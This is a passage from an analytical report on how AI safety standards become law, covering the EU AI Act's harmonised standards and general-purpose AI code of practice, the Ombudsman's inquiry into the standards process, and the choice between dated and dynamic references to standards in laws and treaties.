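The delay will have effects after it ends, because a provider that puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can keep selling that type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A longer delay exempts more systems. Many will probably lose the exemption within a few years because AI products change quickly, but the exemption also gives providers a reason not to change old designs.

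The amendments also require the Commission to request further standards documents for products that fall under both the Act and older safety laws. These documents are to build on the harmonised standards already cited for the Act, so work on them has to wait for JTC 21.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had failed to make the drafting of standards open and accountable. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September and noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones about how to design and use high-risk systems. The Commission replied in February 2026.

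| What the complainant wants | The Commission's reply |
|---|---|
| Publish the experts' affiliations | It does not hold them. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. |
| Publish minutes and working documents | This would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it. |
| Apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups | A ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers, whose expertise the committee needs. |
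| Balance the interests represented | In a 2025 survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. |

The Commission's point about conflicts of interest is strong, because a committee without AI developers would probably write tests that nobody could run. But publishing members' affiliations would not exclude anybody, and the Commission gives no comparable reason against publishing them.

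The survey is weaker evidence. Outsiders cannot open the platform that holds its results, and its "independents" may include consultants who work for AI companies, which is why the complainant also wants consultants to name their clients. Its numbers are also a poor guide to who has time to write the drafts.

The Commission mentions other safeguards. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and national governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. The EU funds four organisations to follow the work on behalf of small firms, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups. The trade union organisation, ETUC, leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the organisation for small firms chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286.

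In its letter of 13 May 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman thanked the Commission for its constructive engagement in an inquiry that was then still open. The inquiry has at least produced a detailed public account of how the standards come about, which no equivalent authority can demand from ISO and IEC. Critics of delegation are right that the drafting is hard for outsiders to see, but the inquiry shows that a delegating authority can be held to account for a private body's work if an institution exists to question that authority.

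### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

For general-purpose AI models, including frontier models such as those behind ChatGPT, the Act provides for a code of practice that firms can use until harmonised standards exist. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and about a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on successive versions.

Work on the code of practice for general-purpose AI models began on 30 September 2024, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025, just over nine months later. The Act's deadline was 2 May 2025, so the code was about ten weeks late. It still arrived three weeks before the duties for these models began, and the EU did not have to postpone them.

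| | EN 18286 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Quality management for high-risk AI systems | Transparency, copyright and safety of general-purpose models |
| Who wrote it | JTC 21, with members from national standards bodies | Independent experts whom the Commission's AI Office appointed |
| Time to completion | 38 months from the request | Just over 9 months from the first meeting |
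| Legal weight | Presumption of conformity | Firms may rely on it to show compliance, but without the presumption |

The Act originally let the Commission increase a code's legal weight through a formal decision giving it general validity across the EU. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, the Ombudsman opened a separate inquiry in February 2026 into, among other things, how the Commission was deciding whether to use this power. Five months later the Digital Omnibus removed the power, on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect" and formal approval was not strictly necessary.

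Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

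The code is the best evidence in the EU for the view that quicker institutions should handle frontier models. It took a quarter as long as EN 18286 and was published before the obligations it covers took effect. It was faster partly because it required less agreement. National bodies did not vote on it, and a company that disliked the result could decline to sign.

The code also leaves much of the hardest detail to its signatories. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models are expected to assess serious risks, evaluate models and report incidents, but each developer defines the levels of risk it will accept. Agreeing on a common limit would take a committee far longer, and might have taken the code's drafters far longer too.

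### The difference between the EU and a treaty

The EU can change its own laws much faster than the parties to most treaties can change theirs. The Digital Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the Kyoto Protocol's Doha Amendment took eight years to enter into force after it was adopted. An EU law of this kind needs the Parliament's approval and a qualified majority of governments in the Council, and it applies in every member state without ratification.

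The Omnibus mainly moved dates and adjusted existing duties, which is easier than writing new technical rules. The Act itself took about three years from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to its publication in July 2024. The EU's legislators were therefore about as slow as JTC 21 at writing detailed rules, and delegation saved them little time. The parties to a treaty would save much more time if they replaced an eight-year amendment with a 41-month standard, so the European experience understates the case for delegation on speed.

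In other ways, the EU case makes delegation look more effective than it would be under most treaties, because the Commission has powers that few treaty bodies have. It can request a standard, send officials to the meetings, reject a poor text and write its own rules if the committee fails. It also pays for some of the work, and one EU programme has given more than 900 European standards experts over €7 million in total. Most importantly, the three-month recognition time depended on the Commission's power to decide for all 27 countries.

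The postponement would also have been harder under a treaty. Under an amendment rule like the Kyoto Protocol's, the later date would have applied only to the parties that accepted it, and the others would have remained bound by duties for which no standards yet existed.

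## Whether a new edition of a standard changes the law that cites it

EN 18286 gained legal effect in the EU three months after publication because the European Commission could cite it with a single decision. Elsewhere, official citation has taken decades, and a few treaties don't require it. Faster standard-setting therefore helps only if new editions gain legal effect, which depends mostly on how the law refers to the standard.

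A dated reference names one edition, so later editions have no legal effect until the law changes. A dynamic reference covers the standard as amended from time to time, so a new edition takes legal effect automatically. An AI treaty could require a management system that meets "ISO/IEC 42001:2023", or one that meets "ISO/IEC 42001, as amended from time to time". The two clauses would have the same effect until SC 42 revised the standard.

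### A forklift standard under both references

ISO/IEC 42001 has not been revised yet, but an American forklift standard gives an idea of how far a law that cites a dated edition can fall behind the standard. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, requires new forklifts and similar trucks to meet the design rules in "ANSI B56.1-1969" (Code of Federal Regulations, *29 CFR 1910.178*, 2014). OSHA adopted this requirement in 1971. By 2022 ANSI had revised the standard twelve times, according to OSHA's proposal to update the rule (Federal Register, 2022).

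| Truck bought in | Edition that applies under OSHA's dated reference | Edition that would apply under "ANSI B56.1, as amended from time to time" |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1969 | 1969 |
| 1990 | 1969 | 1988 |
| 2011 | 1969 | 2009 |
| April 2022 | 1969 | 2020 |

OSHA proposed in February 2022 to cite the 2020 edition, about six weeks before that edition took effect. J. J. Keller's *What are the design requirements?*, an undated guide from a compliance company, still advises readers to watch for a final rule. The proposal would keep the 1969 edition for truck labels and, on construction sites, for inspection, maintenance and operation.

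The old reference did less harm than the table suggests, because manufacturers usually built to the current edition anyway. OSHA preliminarily found that the later editions protect workers at least as well as the 1969 one. Still, a truck built to the 1988 edition was probably safer than the rule required but might not match it. Forklift makers presumably kept up because of customers and lawsuits. AI developers would have less reason to adopt a stricter safety test that no customer had asked for.

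From 1978, ANSI narrowed B56.1 to low-lift and high-lift trucks and moved driverless vehicles and rough-terrain forklifts into separate volumes. A dynamic clause, one that followed B56.1 automatically, would have stopped covering those machines without any decision by OSHA. ISO is splitting ISO/PAS 8800 in a similar way. A treaty with a dynamic reference would need wording for cases where a standard is split or renumbered.

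### The rule on editions in the United States

OSHA could not have chosen the dynamic clause. Part 51 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), which governs how federal agencies cite outside documents in their rules, limits each citation to the approved edition: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 1. General Provisions § 1.51.1 Policy* showed the same wording in January 2025. In June 2026, eCFR's *When will the Director approve a publication?* gave December 2022 as the date of the last amendment to Title 1.

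According to the eCFR, a US federal agency that cites a standard must state its title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. The Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, must approve the citation. To cite a new edition, the agency usually publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, an official body that studies how agencies work, examined the results in 2011. Its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2012) notes that agencies have issued thousands of regulations that cite outside standards. Updating these regulations takes a lot of staff time, and it can be "an immense challenge" for agencies whose statutes require extra procedures. OSHA, for example, must hold a hearing if an objector requests one. It has been working through nearly 200 outdated standards, according to myosh's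 *Proposed update to powered industrial trucks*.

Some agencies get around the problem by not penalising a firm that follows a newer edition they consider equivalent or better. Others update the citation with a direct final rule, which takes effect without a separate proposal unless somebody objects. The Conference encouraged both, but wanted agencies to publish the principles behind their equivalence decisions. It advised against moving the citation into non-binding guidance, which would be easier to update but would not oblige anyone to follow the standard.

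The Conference also raised the problem of documents that cite other documents. ISO/IEC 42001 relies on the definitions in ISO/IEC 22989:2022. Under ISO's conventions, when one standard cites another by date, only that edition applies. SC 42's amendment on generative AI would therefore not apply to ISO/IEC 42001 until the committee revised that standard too, even if a treaty cited ISO/IEC 42001 dynamically.

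### Citation in the Official Journal

The EU lists the editions of standards separately from the law that relies on them. Under Article 13 of its 2009 directive on toy safety, authorities presume that a toy is safe if it conforms to harmonised standards "the references of which have been published in the Official Journal". The directive names no edition, but the Commission's published list does, so only the 2013 edition of EN 71-4, on chemistry sets, supports this presumption until the Commission lists another.

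Legislators don't have to amend an EU directive each time a standard that supports it is revised, but the new edition still has to wait for the European Commission to list it in the Official Journal. ISO published a new edition of ISO 13485, on quality management for medical devices, in March 2016. The Commission listed the European version on 17 November 2017, 20 months later. Until then, a manufacturer that moved to the new edition gained no presumption of conformity by doing so. The old edition kept its legal effect until 31 March 2019 to give firms time to change over.

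Some of the waiting occurs because the European Commission updates its lists of standards in batches. Its record of decisions includes amendments to two lists of medical-device standards on 8 October 2024 and again on 8 April 2025. A standard that just missed the first date would have waited six months for the next.

If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a standard, the Commission must consult experts and decide whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the citation, under rules set out in the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024).

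Other EU laws cite standards without such a list. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, limits how much nickel may escape from jewellery that touches the skin. For the test methods, it refers to "the standards adopted by [CEN]", with no date and no statement on whether new editions apply automatically.

REACH therefore sets the acceptable risk in law and leaves the measurement to a standards body, much as an AI treaty might. The separation is not complete, though. Coated items must stay under the limit for at least two years of normal use, and a CEN standard describes how to simulate the wear. If CEN made the simulation harsher, some earrings that now pass would fail, although the legal limit had not changed.

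### How treaties refer to standards

The WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade takes its general vocabulary from the sixth edition of ISO/IEC Guide 2, dated 1991. ISO and IEC revised the guide in 1996 and 2004, but the treaty still cites the 1991 text. In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body used the 1991 definitions to decide what counts as an international standard in a dispute over tuna labels. Citing an old edition is tolerable for a vocabulary, because governments want a treaty's terms to keep the meaning they agreed to.

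The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health has a dynamic reference. It defines international food standards as those of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body, without a date. A national rule that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the agreement, and a country that wants stricter limits needs a scientific justification. When Codex adopts a new limit, the limit therefore gains weight in trade law at once. [Article 2.4 of the agreement on technical barriers likewise names no edition.]

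The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 requires a country's laws on pollution from its ships to have at least the same effect as "generally accepted international rules and standards". New rules can become part of this requirement without an amendment, but the convention does not specify when a rule becomes generally accepted. Lawyers also disagree about whether an accepted rule binds a country that never joined the treaty it came from.

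The uncertainty matters little in shipping, because the main pollution and safety treaties cover nearly all the world's merchant tonnage. It would matter more in AI. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said few firms had adopted most AI standards, so a developer could plausibly argue that a new edition was not yet generally accepted. But the formula would also protect the parties from a published standard that nobody used.

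The convention on the safety of life at sea (SOLAS) sets a timetable for updates to a standard it cites. It requires ships' operators to follow the International Safety Management Code, a process standard for shipping, "as may be amended" by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), and each change must go through the treaty's own amendment procedure. Governments adopt a change by a two-thirds majority and are normally treated as having accepted it after a set period of at least one year. Acceptance fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors hold at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. An accepted change takes effect six months later, so at least 18 months after governments receive it, and does not bind a government that objected.

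Governments designed this procedure after the 1960 version of SOLAS proved too slow to update, because two thirds of the parties had to actively accept each amendment. They have since chosen to move more slowly than the rules allow. The IMO groups most amendments into a four-year cycle, with the next set due on 1 January 2028, so that shipyards and crews can prepare for many changes at once.

### Objections to automatic updates

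The first objection to dynamic reference is that it lets a private body make law. Legislators can read the 2023 edition of a standard before voting to adopt it, but if they also adopt future editions, they approve rules that have not been written yet. In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let groups of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for their competitors.

Supporters can reply that the private body need not make the final decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the same court upheld a telephone levy whose rate is based on a private company's projections, which take effect if the regulator does nothing for 14 days. The majority accepted the arrangement because the regulator could reject the company's figures. By this reasoning, a dynamic reference is easier to defend if the regulator can actually reject new editions, though it needs enough expertise to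 do so.

A second objection is that people have to know which rules apply to them, and a committee can publish a new edition without announcing it in an official journal. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) discusses a 2022 case on an EU tobacco directive that prescribes ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions. The EU court held that such standards bind the general public only if the EU publishes them, but can bind companies with access to the official text.

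Since 2015, Canada's Statutory Instruments Act has allowed dynamic references, in which federal regulations cite a document "as it is amended from time to time". A person who breaks a requirement in such a document is not liable if the document was inaccessible at the time. This safeguard protects individuals reasonably well, but a company still has to notice the change and needs time to adapt. Manufacturers of medical devices had more than 16 months between the citation of the new quality standard and the end of the old one.

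Letting a new standard change what a treaty requires is harder to reconcile with consent, because a state normally has to agree to its obligations. In 2012, Codex voted 69 to 67 to adopt residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner. The EU opposed the limits and bans the drug. It may keep its ban if it can justify it scientifically, but the vote made the ban harder to defend under a treaty that binds the EU.

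ISO's voting thresholds would rule out such a narrow result for an International Standard, but not for a Publicly Available Specification. Many national standards bodies are private organisations, so their votes are not government consent.

The usual reply is that governments consented to the procedure when they ratified the treaty, as they have in other treaties. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, the parties can, as a last resort, vote by majority to tighten the timetable for phasing out a listed chemical, and the change binds all of them six months after notification. But the governments themselves vote on those changes, so ratifying a treaty that gives ISO the same power would be a larger step, and some parliaments would probably refuse.

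Dynamic references could also slow the committees down. If each new edition became law automatically, companies and governments would have more reason to fight over its wording, and in Farrell and Simcoe's model, higher stakes lengthen disputes. Longer drafting might then offset some of the time saved on recognition.

### The Public.Resource.Org judgment

Charging for standards makes the problem of notice worse, because people must pay to read the rules and pay again when the edition changes. In September 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the nickel test. The Commission refused in order to protect CEN's commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

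On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and annulled the refusal (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*, 2024). It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects. The Court noted that the Commission controls the process from the request to the citation. It also noted that the presumption of conformity can make it difficult or impossible for a manufacturer to prove compliance another way, so a voluntary standard may be compulsory in practice. In its view, people need free access to the law to know their rights and check whether a product complies.

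Kroet reported that CEN and CENELEC believe the judgment leaves their copyright intact. In the Verfassungsblog article, Alexandru Soroiu argues that the court's reasoning requires the EU to publish cited standards in full and undermines that copyright. The court ruled only on a request for documents, so a narrow reading of the judgment supports CEN and CENELEC.

The practical difficulty is money. According to *Uncertainty in standardisation*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), the Commission takes the judgment to cover all harmonised standards, including those derived from international ones, and does not compensate the standards bodies. ISO and IEC, which get part of their income from selling standards, sued the Commission in December 2024. They complain that it failed to consult them and did not separately assess the public interest in disclosing international standards,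 according to *Case T-631/24* in the *Official Journal of the European Union* (2025).

The court has since gone further, ruling on 21 April 2026 that individuals must have access to international standards to which an EU directive refers, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*. If an AI treaty cited ISO standards, its European parties might have to make them freely available at home while ISO went on selling them elsewhere.

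In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules for European standardisation. They would put standards developed under EU law into free repositories and let firms use interim outputs as evidence of conformity (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*). The revised law would cover about 3,650 of the 27,000 European standards in force (ABC Color, *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos*, 2026). The Commission wants to cut the average development time from six years to four, partly through binding deadlines (Eunews, *Technical standards for businesses*, 2026). JTC 21 took less than four years to develop EN 18286, so the main saving would come in other sectors. The Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal.

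Since 2014, US agencies have had to explain in their notices how the material they cite is reasonably available (Office of the Federal Register, *Incorporation by Reference*, 2014). Material can count as reasonably available even if there is a fee to read it. The Administrative Conference found that some agencies had persuaded copyright owners to post read-only copies, which may be the most that a treaty could ask of ISO without paying it.

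### Sunset dates, reviews and objection periods

Some laws fall between fixing one edition permanently and adopting each new one automatically. They cite specific editions but force a decision about whether to keep them. The European agreement on carrying dangerous goods by road, ADR, lists standards for gas cylinders and states how long manufacturers may use each edition. They may build steel cylinders to the 2010 edition of ISO 9809-1 until 31 December 2026, and to the 2019 edition "until further notice". The parties revise ADR every two years and can review the list then. Even so, the 2019 edition was not added until January 2023, more than three years after it was published.

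A sunset date prevents a reference from staying in law for half a century through neglect, as OSHA's did, but the old edition may expire before a new one is ready. For a gas cylinder, the parties can extend the date. For a test of dangerous AI capabilities, extending the date would keep in force a test that no longer works, and letting it expire would leave no test.

Another compromise is to let the new edition take effect unless a regulator objects. A 2008 US law made ASTM F963, a private standard for toy safety, compulsory. A revision becomes binding 180 days after the publisher, ASTM International, notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the commission finds within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. The 2023 edition became compulsory in this way on 20 April 2024. The commission still has to name the new edition in the Code of Federal Regulations, but the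 2008 law sets the timetable.

The International Civil Aviation Organization's council adopts standards that take effect after three months, or a longer period that the council sets, unless a majority of member states disapprove. A state that cannot comply must report how its own rules differ. The UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations works similarly, with a six-month objection period.

The Administrative Conference suggested letting anyone petition an agency to adopt a new edition of a standard, listing the changes, costs and benefits. The agency would publish the petition for comment and could then adopt the edition in one step. This would spare the agency from tracking every committee, but firms would be unlikely to petition for an edition that made their own duties stricter.

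### Recognition time under each design

The figures below mix legal minimum periods with the time that particular updates took, so they give only a rough estimate of the recognition time, *R*.

| Design | Example | Time from new edition to legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic reference | Codex limits in trade law | None |
| Automatic unless states or a regulator object | Aviation standards | 3 months or more |
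| | US toy standard | 180 days from notification |
| | Safety management code under SOLAS | At least 18 months |
| Authority lists each edition | EN 18286 in the EU | 3 months |
| | ISO 13485 (2016 edition) in the EU | 20 months |
| Dated reference with regular revision | Gas cylinders under ADR | More than 3 years |
| Dated reference in an ordinary rule | OSHA's forklift rule | 47 years from the 1975 edition to the proposed update |
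| Dated reference in a treaty text | ISO/IEC Guide 2 in the WTO agreement | 30 years since the 1996 edition, with no update |
| "Generally accepted" standards | Law of the Sea Convention | No fixed time |

For most SC 42 standards, a six-month objection period would be only slightly slower than a dynamic reference. It would add 15% to a development time of 40 months and let the parties reject a bad edition. A dated reference in the text of a treaty is much worse, because the parties may never find time to change it.

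The balance is different for the quick specifications that Roberts and Ziosi want to place under slower standards. If an institute can replace a set of cyberattack tasks in one month, a six-month objection period would mean the new tasks applied only after seven. A treaty that divided the work this way would need two kinds of clause. One could give each new edition of the management standard an objection period. The other could let new versions of the tests apply at once and allow the parties to suspend a faulty version afterwards.
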